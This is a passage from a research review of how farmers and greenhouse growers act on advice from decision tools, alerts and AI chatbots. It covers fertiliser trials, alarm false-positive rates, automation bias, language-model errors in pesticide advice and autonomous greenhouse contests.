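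| Nutrients applied per hectare | +3 kg (not significant) | +15 kg |
| Maize yield per hectare | +0.19 tonnes | +0.37 tonnes |

Before the trial, farmers in the two tailored groups applied about 150 kg of nutrients per hectare less than the program recommended. The group that learned about the price risk closed about a tenth of that gap, and the other group closed almost none of it. Yet both groups changed how they used the fertiliser they had. They adapted the advice, one of the four responses, by following the parts that needed more work but little of the part that needed more money.

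Oyinbo and colleagues suggest that cash was scarcer than labour, or that buying more fertiliser felt riskier than placing it better. Their study design can't distinguish between these explanations, and both fit the finding that only households in the wealthier half increased their fertiliser use significantly.

Telling farmers in Nigeria that the profit was uncertain made them invest more. This supports showing a grower a likely range instead of a single expected gain, although the information given to the farmers was about maize prices, not errors in the program's calculation.

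Money alone doesn't ensure that growers act on recommendations. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* describes a one-season randomised trial in 113 villages in Malawi. Farmers who received only a recommendation based on a test of their soil didn't measurably change their fertiliser use or their harvest. Those who also received a voucher for about $100 of fertiliser applied roughly 30 kg more on the tested plot and harvested about 20% more maize per acre.

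But they didn't buy the products in their soil-test recommendations. About two-thirds of households were advised to apply potassium products, and hardly anyone with a voucher did. About a quarter were advised to apply lime, and nobody did. Instead, the farmers bought urea and a standard blend in about the same proportions as the national subsidy programme provides, although fewer than one in ten had a recommendation for urea. The extra maize came mainly from more of the usual fertiliser, so a researcher who looked only at the harvest would have wrongly concluded that the advice worked.

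In an earlier trial in Tanzania, by contrast, half of the farmers given both advice and a voucher switched to the recommended product, compared with 4% of those given only a voucher. The Malawi researchers suspect that years of the same subsidised bundle had shaped what their farmers expected to buy. Availability, package sizes and unfamiliarity may also have contributed, and the Malawi trial doesn't show which factor mattered most.

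Advice can also work without financial help. In *One Size Fits All?*, a randomised trial of a mobile app for rice farmers in Nigeria, households that received only personalised fertiliser advice raised their yield by 7% and their profit by 10%.

A greenhouse grower can follow a recommendation to change the night temperature at no upfront cost, though the gas bill may rise. A recommendation to remove more fruit from each truss requires hours of labour, and one to install new screens requires capital. The fertiliser trials suggest that growers will follow these recommendations at different rates even if the advice is equally good, so a single compliance figure covering all of them is of little use to a buyer.

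### Chatbots and phone messages

A chatbot can answer a farmer's own question in their own language, which removes some of the difficulties that the Slovenian farmers had. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested one in Pakistan with five people on two farms. Soil sensors measured moisture, temperature, acidity and nutrients. For the first 15 days, participants could see the readings on a dashboard. For the next 15 days, a language model turned the readings into advice over WhatsApp, as text or voice.

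The participants had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week, and one worker never opened it. He said the numbers made no sense to him and that he would rather rely on his own knowledge. But the participants used the chatbot almost every day. Since the same sensors fed both, much of the difference seems to come from how the information was delivered. However, the chatbot trial always came second and lasted only 15 days, so novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

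Daily use led to few documented actions. One manager postponed irrigation after the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough. On the other farm, the chatbot repeatedly warned that the soil was too acidic for the spinach and suggested lime or neem oil. The worker called the advice "solid and correct" but couldn't afford the treatment. Neem oil is a pesticide and wouldn't do much for acidity, so a user's agreement doesn't prove that the advice is good. The message log would show this worker as an engaged user, even though the advice made no difference to the spinach.

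A much larger survey tried to compare what farmers did with the advice they had received. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) covers 450 randomly selected users in Kenya of Farmer.Chat, a chatbot for small farmers. 60 Decibels worked with the chatbot's developer, Digital Green, which supplied each user's last three questions and the chatbot's answers. Interviewers, who did not see the answers, asked farmers what they had done after asking a question. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the chatbot's answers.

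Of the farmers surveyed, 96% said their way of farming had improved, and seven in ten said they had applied the chatbot's recommendations in the past 30 days. About two-thirds of those who remembered their last question said they had taken a specific action or decision as a result. But only 49% of farmers' actions fully or partly matched the chatbot's answer. If that 49% applies to the two-thirds who acted, about a third of those who remembered their last question did something that at least partly matched the advice.

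Even that third may overstate the app's influence, because some farmers would have done the same thing without asking. It may also be too low, since people forget details over the phone. Still, the comparison is much better than asking farmers whether they liked the app. Greenhouse suppliers could make the comparison more accurately, because a climate computer already records every setpoint.

The best evidence from larger, longer studies concerns an older kind of service that has no chatbot. Ama Krushi, in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers recorded messages from agronomists and lets them record questions. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly offered Ama Krushi to half of 13,675 rice farmers. Two of the four researchers work for the organisation that developed the service, and a third sits on its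 board.

In the first main season, the average farmer with access answered 55% of the advisory calls and heard 52% of their content, spending about 28 minutes on the service in total. The researchers still found small improvements in farmers' knowledge and in their use of recommended practices. Yields rose by 1.7% on average and harvests by 4.1%. The share of farmers who used the service at all fell from 94% to 84% over two years, but those who stayed listened about as much as before.

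The effect is modest, but the advice is cheap and reaches millions of people. The result also shows that advice can influence farmers who engage with it little. A farmer who hears one useful message about a pest may act on it and have no reason to listen to the next five.

Randomised trials of AI chatbots that measure farmers' actions are planned or under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* sets out a test of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, with outcomes that include the uptake of recommended practices, yields and income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a similar trial in 317 villages, which began in June 2026 and runs until the end of 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a plan to test whether an AI adviser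 that explains how much returns can vary improves decisions among 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria. Until such trials produce results, the evidence that chatbots change what farmers do comes mostly from farmers' own accounts.

### SIRATAC and EPIPRE

These trials were all too short to show whether people keep using an adviser for a decade. The older systems are more informative about long-term use.

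SIRATAC was a computer system that helped Australian cotton growers decide when to spray against pests. Growers supplied counts from their fields, including flower buds and cotton bolls, and the program advised them using a crop model and thresholds for pest numbers. The area under the system grew from 1,100 hectares in 1980 to 51,000 in 1987, according to Larsen in *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments*. It fell from 48,000 to 32,000 hectares in 1986 before recovering.

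Larsen, who worked for the company that ran SIRATAC, reported in 1988 that about a quarter of the industry was using the system and that 35% had used it at some time. These figures imply that about seven in ten of those who had tried it were still using it, which is better than its reputation suggests, since people often cite it as farm software that failed to catch on. Far more had never used it (65%) than had stopped using it (about 10%). The company had also supported itself financially since 1983, unlike many newer advisory projects.

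Plant scientists in the Netherlands launched EPIPRE in the late 1970s to advise wheat farmers on diseases and aphids. Farmers inspected their own fields and mailed the counts to a central computer, which sent back advice on whether to spray. The system spread to several other European countries, but many farmers left after a few seasons. Its developers thought one reason was that farmers had learned to inspect a field and judge for themselves when spraying was worthwhile.

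*Probing the Enigma of the Decision Support System for Farmers* (2002), by the Australian researchers McCown, Hochman and Carberry, describes a wider pattern in which farmers mostly didn't use the decision support tools that scientists had spent decades building. It attributes much of this to designers' misunderstanding of farm management. Designers treated a decision as a calculation that a computer could do better, whereas farmers decide through experience, observation and talk, and regard the decisions as their own. The researchers' group had more success when it used simulations in discussions with farmers, who could ask what would happen if they sowed later or used more nitrogen.

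### Why growers stop

This history suggests several reasons why growers stop using an adviser. Each has different implications for design, so they are worth checking against the trials.

Growers may not act on advice because it fits badly with their working day, and this explanation has the best support. The Jordanian participants skipped waterings because of holidays and harvests, the Slovenian farmers couldn't convert millimetres of water into hours of irrigation, and growers complained that entering data into SIRATAC was complex and slow. Siratac Ltd. responded with a hand-held terminal that growers could take into the field. In Pakistan, people who had ignored a dashboard consulted a chatbot that used the same sensors. If poor fit is the main problem, fewer questions and better timing will increase use, while better models will make little difference.

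Fit also depends on the data a system receives. The chatbot in Pakistan and the Slovenian system both had trouble because they lacked reliable information about the crop's growth stage. A greenhouse adviser could easily have the same weakness, since people still measure much of the plant by hand. If nobody enters this week's truss counts, the advice gets worse, and the grower has less reason to enter next week's.

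The advice may also be no better than an experienced grower's own judgement. Larsen conceded this about SIRATAC, writing that growers with long experience "may do just as well". For these growers the tool has to save time, but entering data into SIRATAC took extra time.

Correct advice can be worth less than the time a grower spends getting it. If a system changes one of a grower's decisions every twenty days, and each change is worth €40, its advice is worth an average of €2 a day. If the grower spends ten minutes a day entering data and their time is worth €20 an hour, the data entry costs €3.33 a day, so the grower should stop using the system. A novice whose decisions it improves every four days would gain €10 a day, more than the data entry costs, and should keep it. If this explains why growers stop using such systems, experienced growers should leave first, which suppliers could check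 in their records.

Bad luck can have a similar effect. *Understanding decision support*, from the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), notes that farmers often abandon apparently profitable practices when the first returns fall short of what they expected. A grower who follows good advice in a bad season may never learn that it was good. Researchers in the Nutrient Expert trial set out to test whether warning farmers in advance that returns vary reduces this disappointment.

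The explanation that growers don't want to lose the decision is plausible, and greenhouse researchers also report that growers value their freedom, but the trials support it less than one might expect. Before the Jordan trial, the same engineering group had asked farmers and others in the market about automatic scheduling with manual valves. *Design and Evaluation of a Precision Irrigation Tool’s Human–Machine Interaction* (2024) reports that farmers in Kenya and Jordan liked this combination partly because it avoided the cost and complexity of automatic valves, while most participants in Morocco preferred full automation.

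Opening a valve is a chore that few people take pride in, though, and growers may object much more to software that chooses a variety or decides how hard to push a tomato crop. Even with watering, the farmers wanted flexibility over timing, so the tool let them skip or postpone it. The trials also provide little evidence about people who dislike being told what to do, because they are less likely to sign up.

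### When stopping is a success

EPIPRE's developers thought some farmers stopped using it because they had learned what to count and at what level to spray, and no longer needed its advice by post. SIRATAC may have had a similar influence. Larsen wrote that its pest management principles were well established in the industry and that growers saw it as a standard for good practice, although only about a quarter of the industry used it.

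A usage log can't distinguish farmers who have learned the rule from farmers who have given up, because both stop using the system. Telling them apart requires finding out what former users do now. If they still count pests and spray only above the threshold, rather than going back to spraying by the calendar, the system taught them something lasting. Comparing them with farmers who never used the system would also help, since good habits can spread through an industry in other ways. Developers have an interest in attributing a fall in users to learning, so the fall alone shouldn't count as evidence of it.

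Whether growers can outgrow an adviser depends on the decision. Some rules are easy to remember, such as a threshold for spraying or giving more water when the drain EC is far above the feed EC. A grower who gets that watering advice every day for a season will probably stop needing it. Nobody can memorise the best heating setpoint for every combination of gas price, forecast and crop condition, because the answer changes each night. A grower who stops using that kind of advice is more likely to lose something useful, provided the advice was good.

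Even a simple rule can go out of date. Each season, SIRATAC's staff checked how well the insecticides were working and updated the program. They also used growers' data to refine some of its pest thresholds. A grower who learned the rules in 1984 and then left SIRATAC would have missed every later change. In a greenhouse, a new variety or a different substrate could make an old irrigation rule wrong. Growers who have learned a rule still need to be told when it changes, even if they don't need a message every morning.

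## Trusting advice too much or too little

Compliance alone can't show whether a grower uses advice well, because a grower who follows every recommendation also carries out every mistake the software makes. In the Jordan trial, people carried out 51% of the scheduled waterings, but nobody recorded whether the crop needed each one, so 51% could have been too low, too high or about right.

### Four outcomes

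| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The grower followed it | Good use | Over-reliance |
| The grower rejected it | Under-reliance | Good use |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A grower's compliance rate, the share of recommendations followed, doesn't measure either one. Suppose two growers get the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each follows 80. One follows the 80 right ones. The other picks 80 at random, and on average follows 16 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 right ones.

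To fill in the table, a study has to record what the software recommended, what the grower did and whether the recommendation was right. Recording what the grower had already planned also helps.

Most farm studies don't record whether the advice was right. 60 Decibels, for example, checked whether Kenyan farmers' actions matched a chatbot's answers, but not whether the answers were correct. This is hard to record because somebody has to judge the rejected advice as well. If a grower keeps the greenhouse at 18 °C instead of the recommended 16 °C, nobody sees the crop that 16 °C would have produced.

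Alerts about faults are easier to judge, because someone can check whether the fault is there. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from dairy farms. *Mastitis detection on farms with an AMS* (2013) describes a project by Klaske Buma, then a veterinary student, on seven Dutch farms with milking robots. The robots use sensor data to list cows that may have mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, and the farmer is supposed to check their milk. On five visits to each farm, the researchers asked the farmer about the day's alerts, then examined every cow on the list themselves.

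| | Cow had visible (clinical) mastitis | Cow did not |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer checked the alert | 10 | 5 |
| Farmer did not check it | 29 | 377 |

The farmers checked fewer than 4% of the 421 alerts and missed 74% of the clinical cases. They still responded correctly to 387 alerts (92%) because most were false, so overall accuracy can be as misleading as the compliance rate.

The farmers also chose well which alerts to check. Two-thirds of the alerts they checked were clinical cases, compared with 9% of all alerts, because they looked for other signs such as clots on the milk filter or a change in the cow's yield. Finding every case would have meant checking about 12 cows a day.

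The result depends on which alerts count as correct. Another 128 alerts concerned cows with subclinical mastitis, which only a test reveals. If those alerts were also correct, the farmers rejected 155 correct alerts instead of 29. The project also did not establish how much harm the missed cases did, since some cows recover without treatment.

### Why most alerts from a good alarm are false

Suppose a root-zone fault, such as a blocked dripper line, occurs on 1% of days. An alert catches 95% of faults but also fires on 5% of normal days. Over 2,000 days:

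- There are 20 days with a fault, and the alert catches 19 of them.
- There are 1,980 normal days, and the alert fires on 99 of them.
- The grower gets 118 alerts, of which 19, or 16%, are real.

A supplier could truthfully advertise that this alarm catches 95% of faults, even though five out of six alerts would be false. Normal days are so much more common than faults that even a small error rate on them produces more false alerts than real ones.

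The grower gets an alert about every 17 days. If the alerts are independent, there is a 17% chance that the first ten are all false. About one grower in six would therefore walk to the drippers ten times over nearly six months and find nothing wrong. Ignoring a false alert saves a walk and has no bad consequences, so growers learn to ignore the next one.

That lesson can be wrong even though most alerts are false. If a check takes ten minutes and the grower's time is worth €20 an hour, checking all 118 alerts costs about €393. That is €21 for each real fault found, much less than the cost of losing a crop of lettuce.

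Catching the one fault in 20 that the alarm misses would raise the share of alerts that are real only slightly, to 17%. Cutting false alerts from 5% of normal days to 1% would raise it to 49%. Requiring two sensors with the original 5% rate to agree would raise it to 78%, but the alarm would then miss about two faults in 20 instead of one. These two-sensor figures hold only if the sensors make mistakes independently, and two probes in the same dirty tank may not.

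Real farm alarms can be worse than this invented one. *Sensitivity and Specificity for the Detection of Clinical Mastitis* reports on milking robots in Bavaria. At its best setting, one make detected 61% of cows with clinical mastitis and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. Another detected 76% and wrongly flagged 21%. Given how many cows were ill, about 19% of the first make's alerts and 11% of the second's would be correct.

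Farmers seem to learn to ignore alerts. *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) followed four farms in Kentucky for a year, during which leg tags and collars produced 24,012 alerts about cows that were moving, lying or eating much less than usual. The farmers believed 55% of the alerts but went to look at the cow for only 21%, a share that ranged from 2% to 45% between farms. Over time, they became more likely to ignore alerts completely. They were more likely to check a cow when there were 20 or fewer alerts in a day. They doubted only 8% of the alerts, so disbelief can't explain most of the missed checks. The study didn't record which cows were ill, so it can't show whether the farmers relied on the alerts too little or were right to ignore them.

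Alerts can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, followed 102 mastitis alerts from a commercial AI system on nine German farms. Forty of the cows had clinical mastitis within four days, and the farms treated all of them. They also treated 39 of the other 62, seven with antibiotics and most with anti-inflammatory drugs alone. Some of this may be over-reliance on the alerts, but the farms also used other tests, and early treatment may have prevented some cases from becoming visible.

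The German farms had agreed to examine every cow with an alert, so we can learn little about alarm fatigue from their response. No one did daily examinations of the cows without alerts, so we also can't tell whether farmers relied too much on the absence of an alert. A grower who takes a silent alarm as proof that the roots are fine will miss the one fault in 20 that it doesn't detect, and a log of responses to alerts won't include that mistake.

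*Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* recommends that suppliers limit alerts to events the farmer can act on, rank them by priority and report how many to expect under real conditions. For the root-zone alarm, a useful report would be "about 22 alerts a year, of which three or four will be real".

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two psychological tendencies can cause these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a person's advice even when an algorithm's is better. People also reject advice for other reasons, such as the holidays in Jordan.

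The best evidence from farmers is about aversion to algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 250 German arable farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungal disease. Each farmer chose three times between a human adviser and an AI tool and stated how much they would pay for the advice. The researchers told them how often each adviser's past recommendations had improved the economic result (85%, 90% or 95% of the time) and kept everything else about the advice the same.

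According to a later paper on the survey, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), the AI tool would have to outperform the human adviser by 11–30% before most farmers valued the two equally. If they performed equally well, the tool would have to cost 21–56% less. Against a human who is right 90% of the time, even an 11% improvement would require the tool to be right 99.9% of the time. But the farmers never saw a gap larger than 85% versus 95% accuracy, so most of the 11–30% range is extrapolation.

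The choices were also hypothetical, so no farmer had to pay for a treatment or spray a crop. Most of the farmers reported good experiences with their human advisers and rather bad ones with older decision tools, so they may reasonably have doubted that a stated success rate would hold on their own fields. Preferring a familiar adviser is under-reliance only when it leads someone to reject correct advice.

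Experiments that score people's responses to individual pieces of advice come from outside farming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. The two groups together rejected correct advice 947 times and followed incorrect advice 163 times. These counts depend partly on how often the advice was right, but aversion to advice was clearly common.

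In other experiments, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating something in a picture or predicting a song's popularity. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people's use of automated advice fell more than their use of human advice. If growers react the same way, one bad recommendation in the first month could reduce their use of a supplier's system more than the same mistake would reduce their use of a consultant.

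People also let errors through when correcting them takes work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if that required extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A farm that makes managers write an explanation for every rejection adds this kind of effort.

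Showing people more of an AI's reasoning doesn't reliably stop them from trusting its advice too much or too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall conclusion, while others also saw its separate conclusions from each source. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was no evidence that it was right.

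When people could see that the sources agreed, they still treated this as evidence and followed the AI more, including when it was wrong. Seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but mainly because people followed the AI more often, which helps when it is right three times in four. A supplier who measured only compliance, or even accuracy, might wrongly conclude that people had learned to spot errors from the richer display.

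If a greenhouse camera and a climate model use different data, their agreement may be evidence that the advice is right. A grower would need to know how often the advice has been right when the two agreed and when they didn't.

### How often language models give wrong farm advice

Whether growers trust a chatbot too much depends on how often it is wrong, and measurements of that vary widely. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested models on farming questions in Bengali, using Bangladeshi government publications as the answer key. On questions about treatments, including pesticides and fertilisers, the best model answering from memory was correct 43.6% of the time and included invented or unsupported chemical content in 15.9% of its answers.

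Giving the models the relevant government text helped, but they still added unsupported chemical content in 4–7% of answers. This matters for suppliers who promise that their chatbot draws only on trusted documents.

An answer had to match the chemical, dose and unit exactly to count as correct, so many failures were omissions. One small model was correct only 12% of the time but invented chemical content in under 2% of answers. An invented dose is worse than a vague answer because it may destroy the crop. The test used small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models now available would probably do better.

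Weed scientists found a similar weakness in chatbots' English answers. In GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, four weed scientists rated four chatbots' answers to 24 questions that American farmers might ask. The chatbots earned 51–60% of the available points overall, but only 19–43% on herbicide labels. They usually left out important restrictions rather than stating something false. Many old versions of a label are online, but only the version on the container applies.

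Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes an informal test in which eight AI models answered ten questions about growing cucumbers, a common greenhouse crop. Some did relatively well, while others gave answers that were incomplete or potentially harmful for local conditions. According to Vegetable Growers News (2026), the testers considered chatbots useful for identifying diseases from photographs and for general crop guidance, but not reliable enough for choosing pesticides and their rates.

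Timing errors are a particular worry for a grower who has to act today. *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (2025) reports how experts classified the errors in models' answers to agronomic questions. Bad timing or sequencing made up 8.9% of the common errors, and outdated or banned chemicals made up 7.3%.

Other evidence is favourable. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several models' answers to open-ended questions very highly, with no significant differences between the models. In University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, an open-field plot managed on ChatGPT's recommendations finished in the top third of a farm management competition. These results are compatible with the poor scores on labels, because a model can give sensible advice about a whole season and still get a dose wrong, and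 a general rating of its answers may not reveal that error.

According to TechSpot, a farmer in Anhui, China, had come to trust an AI after its earlier advice helped him. In 2026, he sprayed his sesame with a mixture of chemicals it had recommended to kill weeds, and by the next morning the sesame was dead. One ingredient, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds among soybeans, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant.

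Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that when the farmer asked the AI what had gone wrong, it identified fomesafen as the possible cause. He said he wouldn't have followed the advice if it had included a clear warning. The app displayed a general notice telling users to verify AI-generated content, but the notice accompanies every answer, so it can't help them tell dangerous advice from good advice.

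The reported size of the loss needs checking because the sources disagree. OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated, while TechSpot puts the loss at about 24.7 acres. A Chinese mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so 150 mu is about 24.7 acres, and a person or an AI probably confused the units.

Expert review can catch such errors before they reach a field. In *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to adjust fertiliser plans for English wheat when rain, machinery or budgets disrupted them. One of the 18 logged cases was the model's own mistake. It had applied the rules for animal-feed wheat to milling wheat, which needs more protein and therefore often a late dose of nitrogen. An agronomist spotted the mistake,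 and the team reversed it the same day. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but this one shows that the reviewer had to know how the two types of wheat differ in their nitrogen needs.

### What growers say and what they do

Wageningen University & Research's *For autonomous cultivation, you need not only data but also trust* (2025) reports a survey of 137 Dutch growers, which students at Inholland University of Applied Sciences carried out with the plant scientist Anja Dieleman. The growers' views of autonomous growing ranged from neutral to positive. They hoped for better growth and more control over the climate and crop. They saw dependence on technology and high investment costs as the biggest risks, and didn't consider job losses or cybersecurity major risks.

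The growers were interested in investing in the technology but were waiting to see how it developed. If they did invest, they would start with climate control and irrigation. In interviews, some vegetable growers said they feared that algorithms would replace their craft and their passion for growing.

Dieleman wanted to hear from more than just enthusiasts, which makes the survey more useful than a supplier's customer interviews. But the survey was about autonomous growing, and growers who worry about depending on a machine may feel differently about one that only makes suggestions.

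It also measured attitudes, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. The Kentucky farmers believed more than half of their alerts but checked a fifth. A grower can say in a survey that algorithms threaten the craft and then approve every recommendation, or praise the software and never open it. To find out which growers rely on advice too much or too little, researchers would have to compare growers' survey answers with records of what they did and whether the advice was right.

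### Loss of skill

The growers' fear for their craft has a practical basis, because a grower who lets software choose the irrigation strategy gets less practice at reading the crop and the drain. The grower then becomes worse at noticing bad advice, and so has more reason to follow all of it. Over-reliance would increase even if the software never changed. The loss of skill might stay hidden until the software failed or the farm wanted to change supplier.

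Growers can lose some skills without harm, such as working the vents by hand, but it is worth protecting the skills they need to catch the software's mistakes or take over from it. The agronomist in the English wheat project could catch the model's error only because they knew how milling wheat differs from feed wheat.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from farms. The dairy review on biosensors reports that producers worry about losing traditional observation skills and becoming dependent on sensors, but their worry doesn't show that this happens. A proper test would take the advice away for a week and compare growers who had used it for years with similar growers who hadn't.

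Growers can also learn from advice, as some wheat farmers may have learned from EPIPRE when to spray. *Why greenhouse leaders started with autonomous growing*, a HortiDaily article from the supplier Blue Radix about its own product, reports that some head growers expected autonomous control to make it easier to train junior growers, because they would no longer have to explain every menu in the climate computer.

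That could be a benefit if the time goes into teaching juniors how plants respond to light and water. But a junior who never learns the menus may be helpless when the software goes down. HortiDaily's *From algorithms to action* describes a greenhouse conference in Ontario where a panel of AI suppliers agreed that critical thinking and checking results would become more valuable. If so, people will still need to be trained in both.

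Junior growers can enter their own setpoint and a reason before they see the recommendation, then discuss any differences with the head grower. If their setpoints move closer to the recommendations over a season, they are learning something, but they may only be learning to predict the software, including its mistakes. The head grower can check this by including a few cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong.

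## Trials of machine control against expert growers

A grower who overrules a program loses money only if the program would have done better. Greenhouse trials can test whether it would by having software run one compartment while growers run an identical one nearby. Wageningen University & Research (WUR) in the Netherlands has run the best-documented trials, in compartments of 96 square metres. Software and growers each won some of these trials, but in almost all of them the software controlled the greenhouse instead of advising the grower.

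### Four contests

In WUR's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, teams of programmers and plant scientists write software to grow a crop at the highest net profit. Each of the first four contests had five competing teams and a sixth compartment as a reference. Prices and costs changed between contests, so profits are comparable only within the same contest.

| Net profit | Cucumber 2018 (€/m²) | Cherry tomato 2019–20 (€/m²) | Lettuce 2022 (€/m²) | Dwarf tomato 2024 (€/m² per day) |
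|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI team | 24.78 | 6.86 | 5.93 | 0.34 |
| Second | 20.03 | 6.27 | 3.39 | 0.18 |
| Third | 17.15 | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.13 |
| Fourth | 15.10 | 3.35 | 1.47 | 0.12 |
| Fifth | 7.38 | 3.19 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| **Reference** | **21.18** | **3.10** | **4.64** | **0.13** |
| Who ran the reference | Dutch growers | Dutch growers | Listed only as "Reference" | The organisers' own algorithm |

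### Cucumbers, 2018

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first contest, which ran from August to December 2018. Each team's software sent setpoints for heating, vents, screens, lamps, CO2 and irrigation to an ordinary climate computer. Net profit made up 50% of a team's score and sustainability 20%. A jury awarded the other 30% for the software, including how well it worked without manual intervention.

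Sonoma was the only team to beat the growers, by 17%. The five teams averaged €16.89 per square metre, a fifth less than the growers. The last-placed team had trouble with its remote connection and gave its plants very little water for several days, and its harvest never caught up. A farm that bought such software would run the same risk.

Sonoma won by using its lamps more. Per square metre, it spent €2.08 more on electricity than the growers and earned €5.66 more from its cucumbers. With the same lamp hours, it would still have beaten the growers if the electricity price had doubled, but not if it had tripled.

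People had worked out much of this strategy themselves. The team assumed that light was the most important factor for the crop and wrote an expert policy by hand, because the contest was too short for the software to keep learning. All but one of the teams also relied on experts' rules for decisions such as leaf pruning. In simulations, the growers would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting or with its planting and pruning. Hemming and colleagues point out that growers can apply such lessons without AI. The contest's most useful result may therefore have been the advice to use the lamps more in autumn.

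### Cherry tomatoes, 2019–20

The second contest ran from December 2019 to May 2020, with the same division of points. The price of the tomatoes now depended on their sweetness, so teams had to weigh yield against quality. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that all five AI teams beat the growers. The organisers' slides, *Analyses of results* (Elings, de Zwart and colleagues), give the same profits, apart from a one-cent difference for the team in second place. In the paper's table, income minus costs exceeds the net profit, apparently because the costs leave out the young plants.

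All five teams made more profit than the growers: two at least doubled the growers' profit, and the other three beat it by €0.49, €0.25 and €0.09.

The growers had one of the largest harvests but also some of the highest costs. They used 33.0 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 12.9 for the winning team, Automatoes. If both harvested about 14 kg per square metre, the extra heat cost the growers roughly €2.30 per square metre, more than half of the gap in profit between them. This fits van Straten and colleagues' complaint that growers underestimate heating costs. The growers also doubled the number of stems near the end, which increased the harvest, but the extra labour reduced their profit.

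According to WUR's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020*, the growers could enter their compartment until COVID-19 broke out during the season. This access was one of their main advantages, and without it they had to rely heavily on communication with a WUR grower on site.

All the AI teams kept people in the decision loop, and Hemming and colleagues conclude that none achieved fully autonomous control. The Automatoes team included staff from a greenhouse builder and from Hoogendoorn, the climate computer company. Its software calculated setpoints for the next 24 hours, but the crop strategy behind them drew on expert knowledge.

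The contest was closer to a test of experts with software against experts without it, which is encouraging for advisory systems. But the profits came from the people and the software together, so it's unclear which of the two was responsible for the extra money.

### Lettuce, 2022, and dwarf tomatoes, 2024

For the third contest, the organisers tried to remove people from the decisions. The teams practised on one crop of lettuce, then lost access to their software during the second crop, which was scored. The teams had to ask permission to fix urgent faults, according to WUR's *Familiar face leads ‘Team Koala’ to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports that each intervention took €1 off the net profit per square metre. WUR's staff still chose the irrigation and the nutrient recipe.

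Koala was the only team to beat the reference's €4.64. Without the charges, the second-placed team, which needed three interventions, would have made €6.39 and beaten it too.

The software was bad at timing the harvest. All five teams cut their lettuce five to nine days after the heads reached the target weight of 250 grams, while the reference was only one day late. A heavier head sold for the same price, so the extra days mostly added costs.

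In the dwarf tomato contest, the teams lost access to their software 12 days after planting and could never visit the greenhouse. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the programs ran for more than two months without crashing. Some sent setpoints for several days ahead in case the connection failed.

People still had to intervene three times. One program timed watering partly by the weight of some pots on a scale. When staff spaced the plants further apart, the number of pots on the scale changed, which caused the program to stop watering. In the other two cases, a team brought its harvest forward.

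The winning team, IDEAS, made almost twice as much as the next team, mainly by keeping its plants close together. WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) notes that growers normally space plants out so that all the leaves get enough light. An experienced grower might well have rejected a recommendation to leave them crowded. That would have been a mistake under the contest's rules, but perhaps not on a farm, because the plants became so entangled that staff had trouble moving them. The contest did not count this difficulty as a cost.

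The comparison with growers became weaker as the software became more independent. The cucumber and cherry tomato contests included growers, but the AI teams relied heavily on human decisions. The dwarf tomato contest had independent software but no growers for comparison.

### The trial that the experts won

The AGROS project comes closer to a direct comparison. From January to May 2023, Dieleman and colleagues grew the cucumber variety used in the 2018 contest in three compartments. A WUR grower ran the first with guidance from a crop physiologist, a cultivation expert and an irrigation expert. A digital twin ran the second, and a reinforcement learning controller ran the third.

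| | Experts | Learned controller | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|
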